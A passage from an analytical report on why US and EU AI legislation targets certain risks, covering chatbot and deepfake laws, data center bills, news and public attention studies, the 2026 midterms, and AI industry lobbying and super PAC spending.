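California's second law shows how closely the legislation followed particular deaths. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, and it became law about 17 months after his death. A picture in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows his mother holding his photograph at the event where Governor Gavin Newsom presented the new laws. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act may face legal liability. OpenAI supported the bill, which was one of 13 to protect children online that Newsom signed that day.

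Congress has been slower to act. The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to check users' ages. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in the spring of 2026. In August, another set of proposals on chatbots and addictive design cleared a Senate committee. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that this set up a clash with a House-passed package that several senators called "toothless". In mid-November, more than two years after Garcia's lawsuit, senators still hoped to attach online safety legislation to the annual defense bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Legislation on a subject can therefore have support from both parties and still take years if the two chambers want different laws.

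### Intimate and election deepfakes

The product and the harm are difficult to separate in the case of intimate deepfakes. People began posting fake pornographic videos of actresses on Reddit in late 2017, and the technique became famous for that use. Virginia extended its law on nonconsensual sexual images to cover fakes in July 2019, about 20 months later. The previous month, an app called DeepNude had let anyone turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its creator withdrew it within days, but imitators followed.

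Federal law took much longer. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes from 2019 onwards without success. In October 2023, girls at high schools in New Jersey and Texas discovered that classmates had made fake nude images of them, and in January 2024 fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act that June, and one of the Texas girls publicly supported it. The House passed it 409 to 2, and the president signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

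The law came seven and a half years after the first deepfakes but only 19 months after the high school cases. The European Union (EU) followed a similar course. Its AI Act of 2024 required labels on deepfakes but did not ban apps that undress people in photographs. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, made large numbers of sexualised images of women and children. EU legislators then added a ban on such apps to a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the act. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, about 11 months after the Grok scandal and more than seven years after DeepNude.

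In both cases legislators already knew about the products. The scandals may have mattered because the victims were children or well-known people, or because better software had made the images much easier to produce. The dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because more capable image generators made the scandals possible.

Election deepfakes are a partial exception to the pattern of laws following harm. Texas and California restricted them in 2019, when hardly any had appeared in an American campaign. The wave of laws in 2024 is easier to explain by the election calendar than by harm. Several states had already drafted bills before a robocall imitated President Biden in January of that year, and legislators facing election had a personal reason to worry about fake videos of candidates.

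### From tax breaks to restrictions on data centers

Data centers house the computers that run AI and other online services. For about 15 years, states competed for them with tax breaks. Brennen and colleagues found that most new data center laws in 2025 still extended incentives.

Bernard (2026), who tracks data center bills for an environmental justice group, shows in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* how quickly these bills shifted away from incentives. About 98 of 308 state and federal bills (32%) from the few years before the summer of 2025 created or increased incentives, compared with about 54 of 473 bills (11%) in the 2026 legislatures. Almost 90% of the newer bills dealt with problems that data centers cause or were at least less favorable to the centers.

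By the end of July 2026, 47 of these measures had passed. Sixteen imposed new rules on data centers, nine cut existing incentives and 12 ordered studies or data collection. Bernard's total is well above the 28 laws that Tech Policy Press counted a month earlier, partly because he includes resolutions and some measures from 2025. Republican and Democratic states both passed laws. Oklahoma, for example, required electricity companies to charge large users for the costs they create, and Idaho limited where data centers can get water for cooling. The Maine legislature voted to pause construction, but the governor vetoed the measure.

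Residents object to the building more than to the AI inside it, even though this looks like attention to a deployed product. Bernard notes that some activists oppose data centers because they dislike AI, yet this concern is almost absent from state bills, which would also apply to data centers that run no AI. By contrast, at least 13 of the 43 federal bills mention AI in their titles. Counting state data center laws as AI policy therefore exaggerates attention to the risks of AI systems.

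Data centers also show that a subject can gain attention without a death or a sudden scandal. Noise, water use and higher electricity bills build up gradually, but they affect particular districts, so legislators hear about them from their own voters.

### The economy and party politics

Few researchers have tested statistically what predicts state AI legislation. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024), by Srinivas Parinandi and colleagues, linked state AI bills between 2018 and 2022 with inflation and unemployment. Neither depends directly on how many people use AI or whom it has hurt, so general economic conditions may affect how willing legislators are to regulate a new industry.

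However, the study covers only five years, and they were unusual. Unemployment soared in 2020, when the pandemic forced many legislatures to suspend their sessions, and inflation peaked in 2022, when interest in AI was growing anyway. This makes it hard to separate the economy's influence from the others. The data also end just as ChatGPT appeared, so they cannot show whether the economy still mattered once legislators had a well-known AI product to consider.

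The evidence on party is more recent but less consistent. In 2025 Democrats introduced more than three quarters of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked, but Republicans introduced 41% of those that became law. Republican bills often dealt with legal liability and government use of AI, while Democratic bills tended to favour transparency and consumer protection. Brennen and colleagues saw partisanship deepening across technology policy and expected the divide to widen. Democratic states concentrated on privacy, taxes and competition, while Republican states concentrated on children's safety online, data centers and cryptocurrency.

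In 2026 the two parties legislated on more similar subjects. Tech Policy Press reports that six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control enacted laws on companion chatbots or something similar in the first half of the year. Only two states, both Democratic, had done so in 2025. But the share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed, from 32% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. Republican chatbot bills are also more likely than Democratic ones to include strict age checks and parental controls.

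The partisan split among chatbot laws depends on how they are defined. Gluck and Fryc include only laws that explicitly define or target chatbots. Of the 11 in their list from 2026, seven are from Democratic states and four are from Republican states. Tech Policy Press counts more laws from Republican states, enough to put them ahead, probably because it uses a broader category.

### Products, harm or child safety?

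Publicised harm explains the timing of these laws better than product use does. The delay between product and law varies too much to suggest a steady response to use. The delay was 20 months for Virginia's deepfake law, 30 months for Utah's chatbot law (counting from Character.AI's opening), and 90 months for the Take It Down Act.

But harm alone is not enough to get laws passed. Researchers have for years documented discrimination by software that employers, landlords and insurers use. Colorado passed a broad law against it in 2024. Brennen and colleagues report that dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination failed in other states the next year, and in 2026 Colorado greatly weakened its law. Many victims never learn that software rejected them, so few can testify at a hearing. The Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes also made such bills harder for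 Republicans to support.

On child safety, by contrast, grieving parents could describe what had happened, and states had already spent several years writing age checks and design rules for social media. In Kingdon's terms, legislators had a solution available when the chatbot lawsuits began. The administration also exempted child safety from its campaign against state AI laws. The December 2025 executive order listed child safety and data centers among the areas that federal law should leave to the states, and both were among the areas where states were most active in 2026.

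The order can't be the main reason for this activity, because California, New York and Utah passed chatbot laws before it and opposition to data centers was already growing. States also passed more consumer protection laws in 2026, including at least six on health insurers' use of AI, although the order did not protect that subject in the same way. A problem can therefore get attention without involving children.

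The appeal of child safety seems to have encouraged more legislators to introduce chatbot bills without making each bill more likely to become law. Tech Policy Press counted 14 laws from more than 100 chatbot bills, a rate under 14%. That is close to the 12% for all AI bills in MultiState's 2025 count, although the categories differ and some legislatures were still in session. Governors have also vetoed chatbot bills meant to protect children. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might amount to a ban on minors' use of chatbots, and Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill in 2026.

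Most of the laws also protect adults, although the campaigns for them appealed to the need to protect children. Of the 16 enacted laws that Gluck and Fryc list, 14 require operators to tell users of any age that they are talking to a machine.

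## Does attention follow the news and public concern?

State laws on chatbots and deepfakes tended to follow publicised harms, so legislators may have been reacting to news coverage, voters' concern or both. Few researchers have tested this by studying laws. Most have compared what the public and the press discuss with what politicians say or what official documents contain.

### Public messages and Congress

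Schiff's study of public influence on Congress covers January 2017 to December 2019. He collected 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence". He used keywords to label each item by frame, meaning the aspect of AI it emphasises. The innovation frame is about economic growth and productivity, the competition frame is about rivalry with countries such as China, and the ethics frame is about matters such as bias, inequality and human rights. A message could have several frames or none.

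About 19% of the public's messages had the innovation frame, 5% had the ethics frame and 4% had the competition frame. Members of Congress used the innovation and ethics frames in 28% of their messages each, and the competition frame in 13%.

Schiff first tested whether public and congressional messages rose and fell together in the same week. His main model was

$$C_t = \beta P_t + e_t, \qquad e_t = e_{t-1} + u_t + \theta u_{t-1}$$

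where $C_t$ is the number of AI messages from Congress in week $t$, $P_t$ is the number from the public, and $\beta$ is the strength of the relationship. The error $e_t$ starts from the previous week's error and adds a new shock, $u_t$, and a fraction $\theta$ of the last one. The model therefore compares weekly changes, so two series don't look related just because both grew over three years. The table shows how many more messages Congress posted in weeks when public discussion was one standard deviation higher.

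| Frame | Extra messages from Congress per week | Increase over the average week | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if none exists. Only the first two results have p-values below 0.05, the usual limit for significance. The percentages may be somewhat too high. Schiff calculates the first from an average of 6.66 messages a week, but 1,477 messages over three years is about 9.5 a week, which would make the increase about 16%.

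He then used vector autoregression to study the public, Congress and the *Times* together, with delays of up to two weeks. Public discussion accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no comparable influence on the public. The newspaper's influence on Congress was weaker and might be zero. In the same-week models, the newspaper's coverage and messages from Congress each rose with the other.

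Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress's discussion of AI in general and of AI's economic side, but has no special influence on its discussion of ethics. This doesn't show that Congress ignored the public's ethical concerns, because the estimate for ethics is positive, and both estimates are so imprecise that the gap between them (0.46 versus 0.26) could easily be due to chance.

The share of Congress members' AI messages that dealt with ethics rose from almost nothing in early 2017 to about half by the end of 2019, while the share of public messages that did so rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members probably got this interest from someone other than the public, perhaps from researchers and campaigners. However, the public messages came from people who post with #AI, who are an unrepresentative sample of the public because many of them work in technology or sell it.

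### Leading without causing

Because public discussion came first, the public is less likely to have been mostly repeating members of Congress. But this timing doesn't show that the public changed any member's mind.

The public could appear to lead Congress simply because it reacts faster to the same events. If a company demonstrates a new AI system on a Friday, Twitter users might discuss it that day, while congressional staff take until Tuesday to draft a message and get it approved. In weekly data, the public would lead Congress even if no member of Congress had read any of the public's messages. Schiff accepts that his models leave out focusing events and elections, and he warns against a causal reading. He also argues that a hidden common cause is less likely when influence seems to run in only one direction, but the demonstration in this example is a common cause that would produce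 a one-way pattern.

The public posted more than 31,000 messages in an average week, while Congress posted fewer than ten, so even a successful campaign by a few members could hardly have changed the public total.

### Which risks the news covers

Schiff's data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They found links to 178,172 articles from established news sites but could retrieve only 31,252, mainly because of missing pages and paywalls. They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to identify 12,385 articles that describe at least one harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository. The model's categories agreed well with human labels on a sample of 300 harms.

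The four categories below are the ones with a reported figure for every country. The percentages add up to more than 100% in some countries because one article can describe several harms.

| Share of articles on AI harms | US | UK | Australia | South Africa | India | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37% | 37% | 35% | 45% | 29% | 25% |
| Malicious use | 31% | 38% | 39% | 33% | 35% | 35% |
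| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 21% | 21% | 24% | 16% | 26% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 22% | 19% | 16% | 15% |

Failures and limits of AI systems, a category that includes dangerous capabilities, appeared in 20% of the American articles. Human-computer interaction, which covers overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions, was the least common category, at about 9% of all articles.

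American coverage also depended on the politics of the outlet. Malicious use appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets, more than in any other group. Only 26% of their articles covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, compared with 40% at centre-right outlets. Left-wing and right-wing outlets also often meant different things by the same category. Under discrimination, Allaham and colleagues found right-wing outlets complaining that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, and left-wing outlets reporting that mortgage software rejected applicants of colour. Legislators who follow the news on AI bias could therefore want opposite laws, depending on which outlets they read.

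The news ranking only partly matches the subjects of state laws. Malicious use, the category that includes most deepfakes, ranked near the top in the news when states were passing many deepfake laws. Job losses and inequality belong to the most heavily covered category in the United States but have never been the leading subject of state AI legislation. The mismatch is clearest for companion chatbots, since emotional dependence on a chatbot belongs to the least covered category, yet chatbots dominated state legislation in 2026. The news sample ends in October 2024, the month in which Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. The amount of coverage up to then would have poorly predicted what legislators did next, which supports Birkland's view that a single event can matter more than years of steady reporting.

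The categories are too broad for a closer comparison. For instance, a story about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm might count as toxic content. The socioeconomic category combines job losses and pollution with the concentration of power, so heavy coverage of it doesn't mean that reporters wrote much about concentrated power.

News coverage may depend on products. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish articles about AI, found that the number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Articles about short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, increased the most, and those about long-term risks increased less. If this is typical, a legislature that simply followed the news would also follow products, and mostly their present harms.

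### European documents before and after ChatGPT

The European Union is a useful comparison because its legislators were already negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT came out. In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) combined automatic language processing with close reading to study how EU policy documents and media articles discussed risk around the time general-purpose AI spread and the act was introduced. The discussion shifted to emphasise cybersecurity, the uneven distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and the effects of large-scale risks.

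Only some of these themes look like a reaction to a chatbot. Teachers had to deal with ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and mistakes in a system with hundreds of millions of users occur on a large scale. The concern about computing power is closer to industrial policy and resembles the pre-2020 American interest in promoting AI. Kajava and colleagues also can't fully separate the product's effect from the law's, because the public debated both in the same years.

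*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) instead divides the documents into those from before and after the act was adopted. BERTopic is software that groups passages with similar meanings into topics. The earlier documents, many of them from an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2019 and 2020, were mostly about ethical and trustworthy AI. The later ones were about enforcement, documentation, risk assessment and particular high-risk uses. Risk and data protection remained prominent, while attention to AI's effects on the environment and the future of work declined.

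That decline is hard to explain by news coverage if European reporters covered these subjects as much as American ones did. A simpler explanation is that the documents were of a different kind. An ethics guideline can discuss the future of work freely, but guidance on the AI Act has to explain what the Act requires, and the Act contains little about jobs.

### A decade of news and regulation

One amateur analyst tried to link news directly to regulation. The analyst measured coverage of AI and nuclear energy from 2015 to 2025 using GDELT, a global news database, and added Google search data and a hand-made list of regulatory events. After ChatGPT's release, regulatory events on AI rose from 0.15 to 1 a month. In the same period, coverage of AI was unusually positive and searches for it reached their highest level. Once the analyst accounted for searches, the amount of news coverage did not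 improve predictions of regulation.

This is weak evidence against the idea that alarming stories lead to rules, because the average tone of the news is a poor measure of alarm. Thousands of cheerful product announcements can outweigh a few reports of a teenager's death, yet legislators may respond only to those reports. The search data are also ambiguous. People often look up products they want to use, so a rise in searches may reflect use as much as concern.

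The analyst also found that searches predicted more positive coverage, but coverage did not predict searches. McCombs's work on the press would suggest the opposite, although this finding concerns interest in AI in general, not in any particular risk. Tests of whether public attention predicted regulation were inconclusive.

A correlation like this shows only that news and regulation increased in the same years. The monthly rates imply only about 14 regulatory events in the nearly eight years before ChatGPT and 37 in the three years after it, and one person decided what counted as an event. More importantly, most of the pattern comes from a single jump after ChatGPT's release, when the other possible causes of regulation also increased. Nuclear energy could have served as a check, but most nuclear regulation dates from well before 2015.

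This analysis is weak evidence against the idea that more news coverage leads to more regulation, and almost no evidence about whether individual scandals lead to regulation. Stronger evidence would require testing whether regulation rises after months of unusually heavy coverage.

### How much AI matters to voters

Americans dislike AI, but few choose a candidate because of it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reports in *The Coming AI Backlash* that 26% of voters have positive feelings about AI and 46% have negative ones. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

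EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a survey just before the November election in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI as voter concerns. A separate poll in the same article found that 72% of people opposed an AI data center in their community. These results are compatible because many people can hold a strong opinion on an issue without it deciding their vote.

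Polls after the election appeared to disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took its title from a similar exit poll result.

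The difference in questions probably explains most of the gap. A voter who has to name one issue will usually choose the cost of living, but the same voter can call five or six issues major factors when asked about each separately. CBS News itself says data centers were not the most crucial issue. Many voters also object to having data centers nearby, whatever they think of AI. For a legislator deciding what to work on, the 1% figure is more useful for judging what wins elections, and the other for judging what angers people in the district.

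Politicians may also have little to gain from making AI more salient. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested how people in several countries responded to competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives changed which policies people preferred, as expected, but made them less willing to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. The finding may not extend to data centers, where the harms are local and opponents know which project they want to stop.

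### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that greater public attention to AI will make AI policy less responsive to AI. In *Seductive Salience*, he expects AI politics to follow existing political conflicts, while many advocates hope that legislators will pay attention to AI's risks once the public does.

He first argues that AI's effects are hard to see. The benefits are spread thinly through the economy, and some of the worst risks, such as help with biological weapons, may give little warning. Voters will notice that AI is important without knowing what it has caused, so they may blame it if unemployment rises for some other reason.

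Politicians then choose the stories that suit the causes they already support. Leicht's examples include Bernie Sanders, who came to AI after decades of campaigning against corporate power, and Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of the big technology companies. How much support such politicians get will depend on how people feel about the older grievance and on whether its link to AI seems convincing. The actual level of risk may have only a weak effect.

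Leicht concludes that salience makes policy volatile and imprecise. It helps to stop proposals, because people who want different policies can still oppose the same one. He points to the defeated moratorium on state AI laws, which both musicians in Nashville and people who fear human extinction opposed. Such a coalition splits when it has to decide what to do instead. He would therefore keep technically difficult subjects, including frontier model safety, out of public debate for as long as possible. He accepts that this delays the public's say, but thinks elected officials should have a chance to produce a policy before voters judge it.

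If Leicht is right, public concern can raise policy attention to AI without directing it to the most serious risks. His argument is hard to test because almost any concern can be linked to an older one. A fair test would require cases where existing political loyalties and the effects of AI would lead people to different positions.

### The 2026 midterms

The results of the November 3, 2026 congressional elections gave some support to Leicht's argument. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on nearly every issue. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes people who voted for Democrats as united against President Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. Neither article suggests that AI was the reason for the result.

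Candidates who did talk about AI often presented it as the latest case of an old problem. *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* (Garekar, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania campaign ad in which the Democrat Paige Cognetti compared data centers to earlier companies that had "taken what they wanted" and left the mess to local people. Abigail Spanberger had used a similar approach to win the governorship of Virginia in 2025. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that she linked high electricity bills to data centers and promised to make them pay their fair share. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns in 2026, told a panel that voters felt the world was slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done.

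The opinion polls on data centers fit Leicht's argument less well. President Trump had promoted data center construction, so party loyalty should have made his supporters favor it. In a CNBC poll quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 29% of his "MAGA" supporters would support a data center within ten miles of their home, and 40% would oppose one. They were closer to the president's position on a more abstract question. 55% wanted companies to continue developing advanced AI while Congress works on rules, and 27% preferred a pause. Party loyalty seems to have influenced opinions about AI in general more than opinions about a nearby data center.

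Local ballot measures are even better evidence, since the choices about data centers carried no party label. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41. These places were not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where someone has proposed a data center and opponents have organised against it. But the result is too lopsided for one party's voters to have produced it alone in most places.

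Data centers do raise electricity costs in some regions, so these voters were not simply blaming AI for an unrelated problem, even if, as Leicht could reply, electricity prices are an existing grievance. His prediction that AI politics would become detached from AI's effects as the issue grew more salient therefore looks too strong for data centers. It may still be right about job losses, where voters have more trouble telling what caused them.

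Opposition to data centers probably helped some Democrats, though how much is unclear. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had promised a hard line on data centers. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in competitive areas in a Hart Research poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, which publicised the poll, campaigns on climate change and would welcome that result. Most Republicans who opposed a local data center still voted Republican.

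State legislatures acted on data centers and companion chatbots before the election, while AI was still a minor issue in national polls. Legislators will evidently take up a problem that doesn't matter to most voters. It may be enough for a small group to care intensely, as Olson's theory would suggest.

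## Does money explain which risks get attention?

Companies that make money from AI are among the small groups that care intensely about AI policy. Their profits and political spending could affect which risks officials work on. The money that governments and donors spend on reducing those risks could also have an effect, because it pays the people who produce warnings, tests and draft laws.

### How revenue could raise or lower attention

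A product that earns money tends to gain users it could harm and rivals who want rules against it. It also attracts complaints from copyright holders, who want payment for the books, songs and articles that developers trained their models on. Officials may also take an interest because a profitable industry brings jobs and taxes. In that case they will probably promote the industry, as states did by offering tax breaks to data centers.

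Copyright is the clearest case of money drawing attention to a problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, in the same range as the chipmaker Nvidia. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid more than Apple or Anthropic. Mitch Glazier, who runs the recording association, thinks the Trump administration moved towards the association's position during 2025, although he has a reason to tell his members that their lobbying works. Media trade associations also made their case at the Senate's hearing on AI and journalism.

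No trade association represents people who lose skills because they rely on AI. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that policymakers overlook deskilling and addiction, and that priorities in AI safety come from company-led initiatives and technical research. The argument is stronger for deskilling than for addiction, since California limited minors' time on chatbots four months after the paper appeared.

Revenue could also lower attention, because it pays for lobbyists and lets a company threaten to take its business elsewhere. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took this back within days, and the final act did regulate general-purpose models. In the United States, many companies have instead sought preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A company that wins preemption no longer has to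 lobby 50 state legislatures. If the federal rules are weak, it also avoids most of the regulation that the states' attention would have produced.

Businesses other than AI companies could also steer a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out that AI threatens established interests in education, healthcare, finance, law and the media. It adds that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones that keep competitors out. Commercial money can therefore raise attention to one risk and lower it for another, depending on whose income is at stake.

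### Lobbyists and what they cost

According to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, the number of federal lobbyists working on AI grew by nearly 170% in three years, and the number working on data centers grew by 500%. Sludge (2026) puts the 2025 total for AI at 3,570, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. This includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once that year, and most of them did not work for AI developers. Software and services companies accounted for 30%, and the rest came from industries such as healthcare, finance, manufacturing and defense.

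Lobbying spending is harder to add up, and the organisations that try count different things. Bloomberg Government's 2025 figure covers payments to outside lobbying firms in reports that mention AI or a related term, such as "big data" or "smart glasses". *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) gives a later Bloomberg Government figure. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) adds up all federal lobbying spending by 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations, whether or not it concerns AI. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

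| Source | Period | Total | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | All of 2025 | Almost $130 million | Not given |
| Oprysko | January–March 2026 | Over $53 million | Up 36% |
| Issue One | January–June 2026 | $41.8 million | Up 10% |
| POGO | July–September 2026 | About $7.5 million | Up 61% |

The top two rows come from different series. A 36% rise to $53 million implies about $39 million for early 2025, but Bloomberg Government had called its figure of $37.2 million for the end of that year a record. The later analysis must have counted more than Bloomberg Government did.

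Lobbying firms earned almost $420 million from AI work between 2019 and 2025, nearly $300 million of it from 2023 onwards. They therefore averaged about $30 million a year before 2023, compared with almost $130 million in 2025. Issue One notes that Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years ago, so their lobbying can't explain why Congress became so much more interested in AI in 2023. Companies seem instead to have hired lobbyists because officials were already paying attention.

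Older technology companies still spend the most on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology firm. That total covers all of Meta's federal lobbying, including lobbying about social media.

Nobody can divide these totals by risk, because lobbying reports don't give the cost of each subject. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes Anthropic as focusing on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, when it spent nearly $2 million. A subject such as "safety standards" also doesn't show whether a company wants stricter or weaker rules, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight.

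### The industry's fight against state laws

Federal preemption of state AI laws was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). Preemption applies to almost every risk at once, so a company can support it without taking a position on deepfakes or biological weapons. Money spent lobbying on preemption influences which level of government can act more than which risks it addresses.

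Industry did not get everything it wanted. The Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium, and President Trump's later order against state AI laws exempted child safety and data centers, even though AI companies have much at stake in both. Their money may have had less influence on those subjects because voters and parents were paying attention. Many Republicans also support local control over construction, which may help explain the exemption for data centers.

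Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that the White House intervened to spare the heads of Meta and Google's parent company from testifying to the Senate in July 2026 about child safety. It also accuses Meta of trying to add immunity from lawsuits over children's safety and privacy to the Kids Online Safety Act. Even if both accounts are right, the companies did not get the subject off the agenda, and a Senate committee approved proposals on chatbots and addictive design the next month.

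### Campaign money in 2026

Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks with opposing aims.

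Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs with these backers as trying to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promote them. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, while Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Meta also pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to its own super PACs (Issue One, 2025).

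The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan's figures add up to slightly more, with over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First in support. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

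If Leading the Future wanted less attention to catastrophic risk, its campaign against Bores seems to have backfired. A fight over a technical state law became one of the best-known primaries of the year, and the winner agreed with Bores that AI safety matters. But Bores's defeat may discourage other legislators from writing similar laws. That effect would be very hard to measure because no tracker counts the bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

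The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expense in those races was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The election was mainly about the economy, so the result alone is weak evidence about AI, but Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

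Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. This was not true of the Bores race, where the network that wanted stronger safeguards spent almost twice as much. But much of that network's support came from an AI company, so we can't simply divide the spending into industry money and safety money.

### Studies of industry influence

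For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, including a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked about regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Companies can cause it by weakening rules or by seeking rules that keep out competitors.

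The experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, more than any other channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Wei and colleagues treat agenda-setting as one way companies control the information policymakers receive. Most interviewees worried about weak regulation or none, and some about regulation that emphasises certain goals at the expense of others. But most did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

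These answers are evidence of what informed people believed in early 2024, before the super PACs existed. The interviewer also showed the experts a table of possible channels, which may have led them to mention some they would not otherwise have thought of. Leach looked for a less visible kind of influence in Senate hearings, drawing on the political theorist Steven Lukes's idea that power includes shaping what people believe their own interests to be. A company that could do this would hardly need to lobby on individual risks, and its influence would not appear in any disclosure report.

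The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, places more of the blame on advocacy groups. It relies on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists": Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because illegal sales were profitable. In AI policy, the theory goes, groups worried about harm persuade officials to concentrate on potential dangers, and companies then bend the resulting laws to their advantage. If this is right, projected risks should get a great deal of attention. Few federal documents address power concentration, which doesn't fit the theory, but that is also the risk the largest companies have least reason to publicise.

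*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower claim, that companies influence regulators by supplying most of the technical evidence. When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send comments. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests, removed short comments, mass campaigns and duplicates, and analysed the remaining 2,664. They used a language model to find the citations, then sorted them by type and by who had supplied them.

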